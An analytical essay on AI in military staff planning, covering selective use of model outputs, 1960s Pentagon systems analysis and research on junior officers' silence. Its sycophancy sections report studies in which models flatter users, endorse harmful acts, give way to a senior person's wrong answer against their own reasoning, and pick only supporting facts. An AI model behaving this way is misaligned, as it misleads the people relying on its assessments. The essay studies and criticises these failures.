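The wording of a question strongly influences the model's answer. "Which road gets us to the river soonest?" favours the northern road and "Which road can we supply for four days?" favours the southern one, though both are fair questions. Each officer also chooses which documents and figures to give the model, and one may have figures the other lacks. *Improving the Quality and Use of Analysts and Analytics in the Department of Defense* (Levine, Cox and colleagues, 2020) reports from interviews that Pentagon offices sometimes "hoard" data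 to protect their decisions from interference. If only the supply section has the breakdown rates for the brigade's trucks, it can use them to decide the argument or leave them out.

An officer can run a language model several times and choose among the outputs, because the model can answer the same question differently each time, and small changes in wording produce more variety. Suppose an operations officer favours the northern road, but the model recommends it in only three runs out of ten. If the runs are independent, the chance that five runs all recommend the south is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so he has about an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer that supports him. If he shows the commander only that answer, the commander will take it as evidence for the north, although the model recommends the south more often.

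The officer can do this in good faith. He may reject four answers because each seems to miss something, and stop when one looks right. James Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, thought that honest conviction caused a very large share of the bias in government analysis, and that hiring more honest people would not cure it. Schlesinger was then at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation the Air Force had set up, and later became Secretary of Defense.

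Labelling an argument as AI analysis can also make it more persuasive. "AI analysis favours the northern road" and "the operations officer favours the northern road and had a model write up the case" could describe the same work. Some commanders may give the first wording more weight, as Logg and colleagues' online volunteers did with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The first wording is also harder to question, because the operations officer can say that the system produced the claim. Briefings can hide the weak parts of an argument too. Some of the people Levine and colleagues interviewed had seen executive summaries that the analysis did not support, and highly questionable assumptions placed in footnotes.

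Someone then has to respond to the slide. Suppose the operations officer generated his estimate with AI in ten minutes, and it rests on twenty assumptions. If the supply officer needs 15 minutes to check each one, the full check takes five hours, which he probably can't spare in a 24-hour planning cycle. He can let the estimate stand or object without having checked the assumptions.

The commander's preference determines who has to do this checking. Schlesinger wrote that senior officials may accept an analysis uncritically if they like its conclusions, and ask searching questions about the data only if they don't. If the commander already prefers the northern road, the operations officer may never have to defend his twenty assumptions.

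Even a successful rebuttal may achieve little. Schlesinger gives the example of a dam that the federal Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build at Marble Canyon in Arizona. Congress required a cost-benefit case for such projects, and the bureau calculated its costs assuming that the dam would run at an average of 80 per cent of its peak output. After criticism, it lowered the figure to 50 per cent, but nobody insisted that it redo the calculation.

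### McNamara's analysts and the Joint Chiefs

The Pentagon had a much larger version of this dispute after Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961. He brought in civilian economists, several of them from RAND, to examine what the armed services wanted to buy. Their opponents included the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services and the government's senior military advisers. The best known economist was Alain Enthoven. The LBJ Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968) records that he became deputy comptroller for systems analysis in 1961 and an assistant secretary in July 1965.

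Systems analysis was less mathematical than it sounds. Clark Murdock, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019), says it explored what followed from different assumptions and usually did not try to compute a best answer. The economics was simple and compared the cost of one more unit with what that unit would add. In a 1980s interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven gives the example of plotting targets destroyed against dollars spent. The curve eventually goes flat because the missiles you already have can hit everything worth hitting.

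The services had done such calculations for years to work out their own requirements. Under McNamara, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* (1963), a service also had to send up studies of perhaps four or five options with its proposal. For each option, it set out the forces and costs year by year and an estimate of the results, such as targets destroyed. The Secretary could then pick an option that the service had not put first, and the magazine says this happened frequently.

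The analysts also gained the advantage of writing the draft. The generals could object to anything in it, but they were commenting on text someone else had written. *Country Policy Planning and Program Budgeting Memoranda, 1968* (1968) outlines a process that begins with staff discussions that include the services. A draft then goes through the assistant secretary for systems analysis to the Secretary. The services and the Joint Chiefs receive a version only after that, and the Secretary makes his decisions once he has their comments.

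The dispute over the B-70 bomber shows what the office could do with these powers. The Air Force, led by General Curtis LeMay, wanted an aircraft that flew higher, faster and farther than the last one. Enthoven and his colleagues used RAND studies to argue that the main purpose of nuclear forces was to survive an attack and strike back. Bombers sat on a few air bases, where enemy missiles could destroy them. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles were much harder to find, and Minuteman missiles stood in scattered concrete silos. The Air Force replied that it could launch bombers on a warning and call them back if the warning proved false. The analysts answered that bombers had to launch on a warning only because they were vulnerable on the ground. They also produced their own cost estimate, which was considerably higher than the Air Force's. The Air Force appealed to its supporters in Congress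 but lost.

The analysts had no authority of their own. Schlesinger credited a 1958 law that let the Secretary impose his will on the services, and noted that the military had less political support than civilian agencies did. The analysts also could not calculate how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union. Officials settled on the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of its population and half its industry as the standard for deterrence. In a passage quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith describe that standard as the Secretary's judgement. Any calculation of how many missiles were enough had to start from it.

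According to Enthoven, General William Westmoreland saw no need for scientific analysis of which operations were working in Vietnam. When Richard Nixon became president, he promised to root out the "whiz-kid approach" and, Enthoven says, in effect returned the decisions to the professional military. Analysis may have had less influence than its reputation suggested even while McNamara was backing it. DeLeon (1985), in *The influence of analysis on U.S. defense policy*, re-examined several national security decisions that seemed to owe a lot to analysis and concluded that it had influenced them much less than people first thought.

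The military critics objected to how calculation was used, not to calculation as such. Admiral George Anderson, recently retired, complained in September 1963 that the analysts were working "at the wrong echelon, above the professional military level", when they should have been advising officers. The magazine's own objection was that counting known targets destroyed favours missiles, which can't search for mobile or undiscovered targets.

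The magazine illustrated the problem with wartime convoys. Statisticians had found that the enemy sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy, so a bigger convoy lost a smaller share. But bigger convoys took longer to assemble and unload, and they sailed at the speed of their slowest ship. By the magazine's account, less cargo arrived in any given period as a result. The statisticians had counted the losses correctly, but they should have measured how much cargo arrived.

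The services also responded with analysis. In 1963 the Army wanted its own transport aircraft for combat theatres. Its proposal lacked an adequate cost-effectiveness study, so the Air Force, an obvious rival for the work, began preparing one to send to the Defense Department. The magazine observed that when two sides disagree about strategy, either can use cost-effectiveness arguments to support its case.

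The services already had some analysts. Story's *A Short History of Operations Research in the United States Navy* (1968) says the Navy was doing operations research before the field had a name. IDA's *Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1980) describes an evaluation group that served the Joint Chiefs from 1948. But McNamara gave the services more reason to employ analysts. The Army's analytical community grew greatly between 1961 and 1973, according to Shrader's *History of Operations Research in the United States Army* (2008).

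Enthoven and Smith defended their office in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They argued that good analysis lets a senior leader question proposals and settle disputes, and that a leader without it is "merely serving as a referee or a helpless bystander". They also wanted analysis to be open and explicit, so that anyone who disagreed could find the assumption to challenge. In a later interview, Enthoven said generals were as smart as other professionals, but that a man who had spent his life developing bombers would tend to want more bombers. A new weapon such as the missile submarine had nobody to argue for it in the bargaining.

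Schlesinger gave systems analysis "two and a half cheers". He thought it forced advocates to reveal what their programmes cost, and that even people who used analysis as camouflage would end up with sharper judgement.

These accounts are partisan. Enthoven was defending his own record, and the Air & Space Forces Association, which publishes the magazine, exists partly to support the Air Force. Still, Enthoven's interview explains much of the anger. The Air Force had paid him to do the same kind of analysis at RAND, as confidential advice. It was surprised, and some of its people were hurt, when he began doing it for the Secretary. A staff section might feel much the same when the chief of staff starts using the section's own planning tool to check its estimates.

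### What happened once everyone had analysts

Half a century later, analysts work throughout the Pentagon, and their studies don't reliably correct one another. Levine and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, reviewed 41 studies by the services, the Secretary's staff and outside research centres. Only 21 considered a reasonable set of alternatives. The analysis supported the conclusions in 18 of the 41 studies and did not in another 18. Some studies appeared to have been constrained to endorse what the service already wanted. The reviewers admit that these judgements are subjective and that the sample doesn't represent the whole department. Their institute had written or co-written ten of the studies.

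A study written to justify a choice can still undermine it. The Army's analysis of the Ground Combat Vehicle, a planned troop carrier, looked only at small engagements and recommended only a vehicle that could carry a full squad, as the Army wanted. But the analysis also showed that the Army couldn't afford such a vehicle, and the Army cancelled the programme. This fits Schlesinger's view that people can learn something from producing analysis as camouflage for a choice. A staff section that has a model write its justification may not learn about such problems, because nobody in the section has worked through the figures.

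### A language model and the map of US commands

The Unified Command Plan is the classified document that divides regions and functions among the combatant commands. The Pentagon revises it every two years, and each revision starts a dispute over budgets and authority. Benjamin Jensen, Kathleen McInnis and Jose Macias of the Center for Strategic and International Studies used a language model to take part in this dispute in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan*.

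They tailored the model with retrieval-augmented generation, which requires no retraining. Software finds relevant passages in a chosen library, and the model uses them to write its answer. Their library had more than 600 texts: 119 earlier studies on reforming the plan, 70 documents on Chinese doctrine and competitive strategy, 205 on deterrence, military history and operational art, and 232 excerpts on international relations theory.

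The model first summarised the criticisms in the earlier studies. The researchers then asked it to write a scenario of global competition between the United States and China, and to recommend a new set of commands that would let the United States counter the Chinese Communist Party. This prompt contains two assumptions, that the commands should change and that China is the reason. The researchers ran the prompt four times, each time with different parts of the library, and summarised the results.

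| Texts emphasised in the run | What the model recommended |
|---|---|
| Competitive strategy and Chinese doctrine | A leading role for Indo-Pacific Command, a larger Cyber Command, and new commands for intelligence and economic security |
| Deterrence, military history and operational art | Merging four regional commands into two, merging Cyber Command with Space Command, and a new command for economic competition |
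| Realist theory | Managing escalation and coordinating government agencies, whatever the command structure |
| Constructivist and critical theory | A new global engagement command, to compete over ideas and narratives |

The model recommended closer links between military and non-military power in all four runs. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every run started from the same summary of earlier criticisms and the same question about China. The researchers say that much of the model's summary matched the existing debate.

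The proposal to merge the space and cyber commands has less support. The article says the model "kept generating" designs that combined these functions and presents the merger as a pattern across the runs, but the merger appears in only one of its four run summaries. In the first run, the model instead expanded Cyber Command and added more functional commands. The article doesn't print the full outputs, so readers can't check whether they contain other mergers.

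The researchers call their results "illustrative, not conclusive" and say the model came up with nothing especially new. But they write that staff working on the next plan "must at least answer the question" of why the United States shouldn't merge the two commands. People who would keep the commands separate now have to make their case, although the merger appeared in only one summary out of four. The merger may be a good idea, and the researchers add an argument they say the model had not mentioned, that it could save money. Nothing in the article shows that anyone in the Pentagon changed position because of it. The article is indirect evidence about headquarters, since a think tank wrote it for the public and no commander had to choose between rival briefings.

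### When every section can generate its own case

An opponent of the merger could assemble a different library, ask a different question and publish the opposite result within days. In the 1960s, a service that wanted to answer McNamara's office needed trained people. Schlesinger warned that agencies would find it easy to learn the language of systems analysis but very hard to accept its spirit. With a language model, a staff section can produce text in that language without learning it.

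If every section has the same tool, the advantage may cancel out. The operations officer produces a paper for the northern road, the supply officer produces one for the southern road, and the commander has two polished papers instead of two opinions. But sections that share a model may still have different live data, reference documents or instructions for their bots, and one section may also have a captain who is unusually good at getting what he wants from the model. These advantages are harder to notice when both papers look equally professional.

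Competing papers can be more useful than a single one. If the northern section assumes in its paper that a bridge will hold and the southern section assumes it won't, the commander knows where to send his engineers. Schlesinger was less worried about biases that clash than about biases that reinforce each other. The two sections could argue about the roads while both rely on the same AI-drafted estimate of where the enemy is, and neither would have a reason to question it.

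Comparing the papers also takes time. If five sections each generate two papers, and each paper rests on twenty assumptions, the staff has 200 assumptions to check. At fifteen minutes each, that takes 50 hours. The staff won't do it, so the commander will have to judge the papers by something quicker, such as his first instinct, the rank of the officer presenting, or which section has been right before. A section's record is probably the best of these guides, but officers rotate through staff posts, and many will leave before the commander has seen enough of their estimates to know how reliable they are.

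## When the AI agrees with the commander

A commander who gets one paper recommending the northern road and another recommending the southern road can at least see that his staff disagree. If he has already mentioned that he prefers the northern road, he may get only one paper, and the language model that helped write it may have recommended that road because he prefers it. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong.

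*Pander Score* (2026) defines pandering as support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance more than the user's new evidence justifies. A model can therefore change its answer without being sycophantic. If the commander tells the model that engineers repaired the northern bridge last night, it should rate the northern road more highly, but it should barely change its rating if he says only that he is convinced, because his confidence is weak evidence about the road.

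### How models learn to agree

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of human writing. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) points out that such writing tends to be affirming and to avoid confrontation. To then train the model on human approval, developers have people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and they train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model.

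Training on human ratings can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. Suppose that raters, given two equally good answers, pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and the language model can increase its reward by agreeing in every conversation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reported that human feedback can encourage answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) cites a later formal demonstration that this training amplifies sycophancy because endorsing the user's beliefs is correlated with higher reward.

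The effect can be strong enough for ordinary users to notice. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users found that it would endorse even a risky business idea, as LaMontagne recounts in *AI Sycophancy*.

### From the commander's remark to the slide

Suppose the commander remarks at the end of mission analysis that he likes the northern road. The operations officer asks a model to assess the courses of action and properly includes the commander's guidance in the prompt. The model describes three strengths of the northern road and one manageable risk. A captain pastes this into a slide headed "AI assessment" and leaves out the prompt. The next morning the commander reads that the analysis supports the northern road. He neither wrote nor saw the prompt, so he has no reason to recognise his own remark in the analysis.

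The problem in this example is that a commander's guidance contains both orders and opinions, not that an officer ran the model ten times and kept the answer that best supported his argument. The model should plan around an order such as "Be across the river by Thursday", but it should test an opinion such as "The northern road is the best way there". If the prompt reads "the commander intends to advance by the northern road", it could be either, and a good staff officer would ask the commander which he meant.

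No published study follows a commander's preference through a headquarters in this way. The evidence comes from tests of models on their own and studies of civilians who asked models about their personal lives.

### How much models agree, and what it does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared AI models with people. The researchers gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Of the prompts, 3,027 were ordinary requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers used only posts where the forum had decided that they were. The other 6,560 described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had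 done or proposed to do.

The main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' figure was 48 higher. On the Reddit posts, the human figure was 0 and the models' was 51. A rise from zero can't be expressed as a percentage, and 49 is about the average of the two gaps. If the gaps are in percentage points, the models endorsed users' actions about 87 per cent of the time on ordinary advice requests, more than twice the human rate. But that rate excludes answers that took no clear side, and the typical model took a side in only about 885 of its 3,027 answers to these requests. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts.

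Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in someone else's quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. People who got agreeable replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by roughly 62, 43 and 25 per cent in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, and they trusted the agreeable AI more.

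Participants who believed the reply came from an AI were swayed about as much as those who believed it came from a person, so a slide headed "AI assessment" doesn't put the commander on his guard. The effect was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective, but people seem to be bad at judging objectivity. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the agreeable and the critical AI as equally objective. One possible reason is that the models rarely told users they were right and instead expressed approval in neutral, academic language. Army staff writing is at least as neutral, so a staff paper describing the northern road as "feasible and acceptable" doesn't read like flattery.

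Quarrels with a girlfriend are very different from decisions about river crossings. The human baseline also makes the result hard to apply to a headquarters, because strangers on Reddit can be as rude as they like, while a staff officer's next posting may depend on the person he is advising. The gap between a model and a nervous staff could therefore be much smaller than 49 points.

### Asking and asserting

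Dubois and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether the wording of a prompt affects how sycophantic a model's answer is. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into ten assertions. They gave all 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models grade the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

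Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. These scores measure how sycophantic the answers were, not how often the models agreed with users. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty. On the statistical model's scale, a plain statement scored −0.14, "I believe" scored 0.72 and "I am convinced" scored 0.82, so most of the rise came from presenting the claim as someone's belief. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes". A commander who types his own view into the tool may therefore get slightly more agreement than a staff officer who reports it for him.

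Part of the main result is built into the test, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Turning an assertion into a question works as a remedy for the same reason. When a separate model did this first, the sycophancy score fell from 1.13 to −0.55, compared with 0.51 when the researchers simply told the model not to be sycophantic. Two of the three models tested also served as graders, so they partly graded their own answers. The AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary adds that the prompts were artificial, each conversation lasted a single turn, and the topics had no factually correct answer. By contrast, the question of whether the brigade will run out of fuel has a correct answer.

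Telling a model to be critical may fail when a headquarters needs it most. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy had the smallest effect when users sounded most committed to their view. Asking models to reason through counterfactual cases before answering worked much better for most of them, but Claude Haiku over-corrected and began to lean against its users.

### Does a colonel get more agreement than a captain?

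One alarming claim is that the more experience and conviction a commander expresses to the AI, "the greater the likelihood the model will cave to the user's expectations". The claim's origin is unclear. One page of an online research log, *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), credits it to a Georgetown University report on military AI. Another page from the same day credits it to the Science study, by way of a television station's website. The Science study is an unlikely origin, since its experiments were about personal advice and didn't vary the user's seniority. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis until someone identifies the test behind it.

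The results from the AI Security Institute support the part about conviction. The closest test of the part about experience comes from medicine. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, with a hint that a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician favoured a particular wrong answer. The more senior the person, the more often the models gave in. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut their accuracy to 15, 29 and 34 per cent, while the first-year student's had almost no effect. In one case a model worked through the physiology correctly and then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted its reasoning. An officer who skimmed the reasoning and found it sound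 could easily miss the contradiction.

The physician was a third party mentioned in the prompt, not the user, which is quite close to a staff officer typing "the commander thinks". But the three models were tiny by current standards, and results for larger models are more mixed. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on trivia and attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified source overturned 45 to 88 per cent of correct answers in seven of the eight models. The expert user had a smaller effect on most of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both. They also cite earlier work in which a user's stated expertise made little difference on its own.

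A commander's opinion might therefore do more damage if it is written in a document than if he only mentions it. If the staff load his planning guidance into a tool as an official reference, the model may treat "the northern road is best" as sourced information. Nobody has tested this with planning guidance. The problem would be hard to spot, because loading official documents into the tool is normally good practice.

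The role assigned to the model could also matter. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of the same small model rate film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. The copy labelled "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials, and the copy labelled "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24 per cent. A prompt that casts the model as the colonel's assistant might also make it more deferential, though the study tested models deferring to each other rather than to people. The labels also stopped working when Barkett gave the senior title to the weaker of two different models.

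None of these tests used military ranks, and most varied status and knowledge together. Physicians know more medicine than first-year students, so some deference to them is sensible. A colonel probably knows more than a captain about crossing rivers, but perhaps not about how often the brigade's trucks break down. Units could easily test their own tools by submitting the same flawed plan under the names of a lieutenant, a colonel and a general, and comparing the answers.

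### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose the commander thinks his plan has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and asks an analyst to check it. The analyst endorses 80 per cent of good plans and 30 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, she would endorse 80 good and 30 bad, so 80 of the 110 plans she endorses are good. Her endorsement should raise the commander's confidence to 73 per cent.

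Now suppose that he asks a sycophantic model, which endorses 95 per cent of good plans and 85 per cent of bad ones. It would endorse 180 of the 200 plans, of which 95 are good, so its endorsement should raise his confidence only to 53 per cent. In general, where p is his confidence beforehand, g is the share of good plans that the adviser endorses and b is the share of bad ones:

confidence after an endorsement = (p × g) / (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

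These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real analyst or model. They also allow some less obvious comparisons:

| What the commander hears | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| The analyst endorses it | 73% |
| The model endorses it | 53% |
| The analyst objects | 22% |
| The model objects | 25% |
| The analyst objects and the model endorses it | 24% |

An objection from the sycophantic model is nearly as informative as one from the analyst, so a commander should take it seriously. The model objects less often, though, to 20 of the 200 plans compared with the analyst's 90.

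The model's endorsement does harm when the commander overvalues it. If he gives it the same weight as an analyst's, he will be 73 per cent confident in the plan when he should be only 53 per cent confident. If his analyst objects and the model endorses the plan, his confidence should be 24 per cent, assuming that their errors are independent. Giving them equal weight would put it at 43 per cent, and he would miss most of the analyst's warning. If three section bots endorse the plan and he counts each as an independent analyst, he will be 95 per cent confident. Three independent models as sycophantic as this one would justify only 58 per cent, and bots that share a model would justify even less.

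A model can also mislead the commander without telling him anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a rational user is likely to grow increasingly confident in a wrong hypothesis when an AI picks examples that fit it instead of representative ones. In a headquarters, the AI might give five accurate facts in favour of the northern road and leave out the report about the weak bridge.

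### Warnings from military writers

Kwik (2025) argues in *Digital Yes-Men* that AI sycophancy in armed forces aggravates officers' existing biases in the short term and leads the whole organisation to trust its software too much in the long term. The Asser Institute, where he works, gives the example of an officer who reads in a model's output that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing.

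To reduce sycophancy, Kwik proposes that developers fine-tune models to challenge wrong assumptions and that armed forces train officers to avoid wording that triggers agreement. He considers the training necessary because no design will remove sycophancy completely, and he suggests further procedures for when it still appears. His account is theoretical, though Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trust agreeable models more gives the long-term argument some support. The training also has to reach the officers who write the prompts, who may be captains rather than the commander. They would have to leave the commander's opinion out of the prompt, and some will hesitate to alter a superior's words.

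China's military press has raised the same concern. Liu, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, describes an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, apparently from June 2026. The article called sycophancy a "severe threat" and warned that AI could validate commanders' existing choices by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. Liu mentions no incident, so the article is better evidence of official worry than of a problem in Chinese headquarters. An essay in War on the Rocks says Xi Jinping hopes machines will compensate for commanders he doesn't fully trust. If that is right, the worry makes sense, because software that agrees with those commanders would be useless for that purpose.

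### A model has no career to protect

Human staffs also flatter their commanders, as the throwaway plans show. By the arithmetic above, a frightened staff that endorses 95 per cent of good plans and 85 per cent of bad ones is exactly as useful to a commander as the sycophantic model.

The model has some advantages over that staff. It has no career at stake, and an officer can ask it for objections at two in the morning without embarrassing anyone. The executive officer at Fort Polk used AI in roughly this way, to generate awkward questions. The Stanford researchers found that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it somewhat more critical. Newer models may also need less correction, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the AI Security Institute's tests.

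A model asked for five objections to a plan will usually produce five, whether the plan is good or bad, so the commander can't judge the plan by whether the model found any. He learns something from an objection only if it is specific enough to check, such as a warning that a bridge may not carry the brigade's heaviest vehicles, and somebody then checks it.

A commander can also learn how far to trust a person's agreement. After a year with the same operations officer, he probably knows whether "yes, sir" means that the plan is sound. He has less chance to learn this about a model, and an update can change the model's behavior overnight, as happened with GPT-4o.

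Agreeable software may also affect how a commander hears his own staff. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms its users' views with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges them. Its title gives the main finding. If that holds for commanders, they will find a blunt logistics officer more tiresome to listen to, even though his estimates are no worse than before.

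## Why junior officers stay silent, and what AI changes

The logistics officer may also decide that speaking up isn't worth the trouble. Researchers who study voice and silence look at whether subordinates raise concerns with superiors or keep them to themselves. The studies described here took place in offices, student teams and airliners, so applying them to a military staff is an inference. Airliner cockpits are the closest match, because they have ranks, procedures and one person in command.

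### What people keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common subject was the performance or competence of a colleague or superior (37.5 per cent). The category closest to objecting to a plan was disagreement with a policy, a decision or a boss's position, which 22.5 per cent had kept quiet about.

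They gave these reasons, often more than one each:

| What they feared or expected | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| It would upset or embarrass someone else | 20% |

About a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank. Punishment came only fourth. The interviewees worried more about being seen as difficult, because they needed other people's help to do their jobs. A supply officer likewise depends on the operations section for convoy timings, and may let a doubtful plan pass to keep getting them early.

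The interviewers asked whether people had ever stayed silent, so the 85 per cent doesn't show how often they did. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey, of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Silence also spreads. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) uses that term for widespread withholding of information about problems, sustained by a shared belief that speaking up is unwise. In the interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had stayed silent said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. A commander who sees six officers accept a plan may assume that each judged it sound independently, when each has a doubt and has noticed that nobody else is speaking.

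### Rules that nobody wrote down

People can also stay silent without feeling afraid. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and developed questionnaires to measure five of them. These beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other known factors could.

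Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice* reproduces some of the rules about speaking up: you shouldn't raise a problem without a clear solution, criticise the boss's area in front of people higher up, or surprise him in front of the group. People also believe that "going along quietly" is better for a career than suggesting improvements. Breaking these rules can feel like bad manners. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, say the reluctance to speak up is sometimes "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear.

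Objecting at a decision briefing usually breaks several of these rules at once. The captain has to speak in front of the commander, his boss's boss. Unless he has warned his section head and the chief of staff, he surprises both. And he probably has a doubt about one bridge but no alternative plan to offer.

Amy Edmondson also studies psychological safety, the shared belief that one can speak up in a group without punishment or humiliation. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, she writes that people follow an implicit logic that "safe is better than sorry", and hold back even suggestions for improving a work process. A headquarters that wants to know whether its officers stay silent therefore has to ask about minor suggestions as well as warnings of disaster.

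Leaders above the immediate boss also set these expectations. Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, interviewed 89 people in four units of a large technology company. When the interviewees explained their beliefs about speaking up, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. For a captain on a brigade staff, those leaders include the brigade commander and probably the division commander. A story about how a general once treated someone who objected could keep officers silent on a staff he has never visited.

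### Leaders who feel powerful

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments on what happens to a team when its leader feels powerful. In the first, 106 students in 20 teams played a computer simulation of climbing Everest, in which each member held different information about weather, health or supplies. Half of the leaders had written a few sentences the day before about a time when they had power. Teammates rated these leaders as less open to ideas and estimated that they did 33 per cent of the talking, compared with 19 per cent for the other leaders. The teams they led achieved 59 per cent of their goals, compared with 76 per cent for the other teams.

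The second experiment resembles a staff's problem more closely. Teams of three had 30 minutes to solve a murder. Every member had the same 45 clues, but eight more were divided among them, so the team was unlikely to identify the killer unless everyone spoke. In some teams, one person wore a name tag reading "LEADER". When that person had written about power beforehand, 3 of 12 teams found the killer, compared with 9 of 12 when the leader had written about grocery shopping. In teams where nobody wore the tag, writing about power made no significant difference. Tost and colleagues conclude that a domineering person quiets a group only if the others accept his right to dominate it, which officers do with a commander every day.

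A third experiment, in which teams of four chose a finance chief, found the same pattern. None of the nine teams whose leader felt powerful picked the best candidate, compared with five of the nine teams with an ordinary leader. The gap disappeared when the instructions reminded leaders that every member had something unique to contribute.

These effects are very large for a few sentences of writing, and they come from very few teams. Gino is also a co-author, so the caution about the same researchers' paper on advice-taking applies here too. The paper reports identical reliability statistics for its communication scale in the second and third experiments, although the teams differed in size and membership. That may be only a copying error, but it is another reason to want an independent replication before relying on the numbers.

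### Co-pilots who spoke and co-pilots who didn't

*Silence That May Kill* (Bienefeld and Grote, 2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members, who reported staying silent on half of the occasions when they could have spoken up. First officers (co-pilots) and pursers (who lead the cabin crew) were silent most often. Crew members gave much the same reasons as the office workers, mainly fear of damaging relationships and of being punished, but also cited operational pressure.

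Cockpit recordings seem to contradict this. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. In all but two, someone in the flight crew raised a concern about a hazard.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Noort and colleagues counted any mention of a hazard, even "lot of birds here", by captains as well as juniors, so their figure doesn't mean that co-pilots challenged their captains in 170 accidents. The transcripts also omit anything a pilot noticed but didn't mention. Every flight in the sample had an accident, so flights saved by a timely warning are missing.

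The transcripts show that in 33 accidents crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns, and that they listened less to junior colleagues than to captains. On Kalitta 808, the flight engineer twice warned that the aircraft was losing airspeed while the rest of the crew searched for a strobe light. The aircraft stalled and crashed. Juniors raised fewer concerns where crews listened badly, although listening explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between transcripts. Noort and colleagues compared averages for whole transcripts, so their results don't show whether the poor listening came before the silence.

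Juniors also spoke up less at airlines from countries where people more readily accept steep hierarchies. Captains at those airlines weren't measurably worse at listening, so the juniors may have been reacting to what they expected a captain to do. In the same way, junior officers who have just arrived from a headquarters where speaking up was less welcome could stay silent even under a commander who thinks of himself as a good listener.

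Counting objections is a poor way to check whether junior officers feel free to speak. Over the decades, flight crews listened better and raised fewer concerns. Noort and colleagues suggest that pilots don't need to repeat themselves when their crewmates listen. A quiet briefing could mean that the officers are afraid, or that the commander settled their objections the day before.

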